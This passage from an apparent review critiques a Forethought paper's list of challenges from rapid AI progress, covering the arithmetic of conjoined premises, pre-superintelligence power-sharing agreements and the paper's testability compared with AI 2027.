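This avoids much of the conjunction problem. A story with ten steps is correct only if all of them happen, but a list of ten challenges can be useful even if only one arises. If each challenge has an independent probability of 0.3, the probability that at least one arises is about 0.97. But the challenges share a premise. If a century of progress in a decade has only a 50% chance, and the challenges arise only in that case, that probability falls to about 0.49. Preparing for the listed challenges also may not protect against problems that nobody thought to include, and the paper itself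 mentions technologies that nobody has yet anticipated.

Planners could leave some challenges for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve, but others would arrive before it did, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. The paper gives the example of an agreement to share power, which a country or company would have little reason to sign once it held all the power. It also recommends spreading control of data centres more widely and starting work now on property law for space.

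This approach is harder to test than *AI 2027*, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, so everyone could see that it had missed. A warning about new weapons that gives no date is almost impossible to prove wrong. Forethought could make its list easier to test by stating, for each challenge, what people should expect to see by 2028 if its premise is right.
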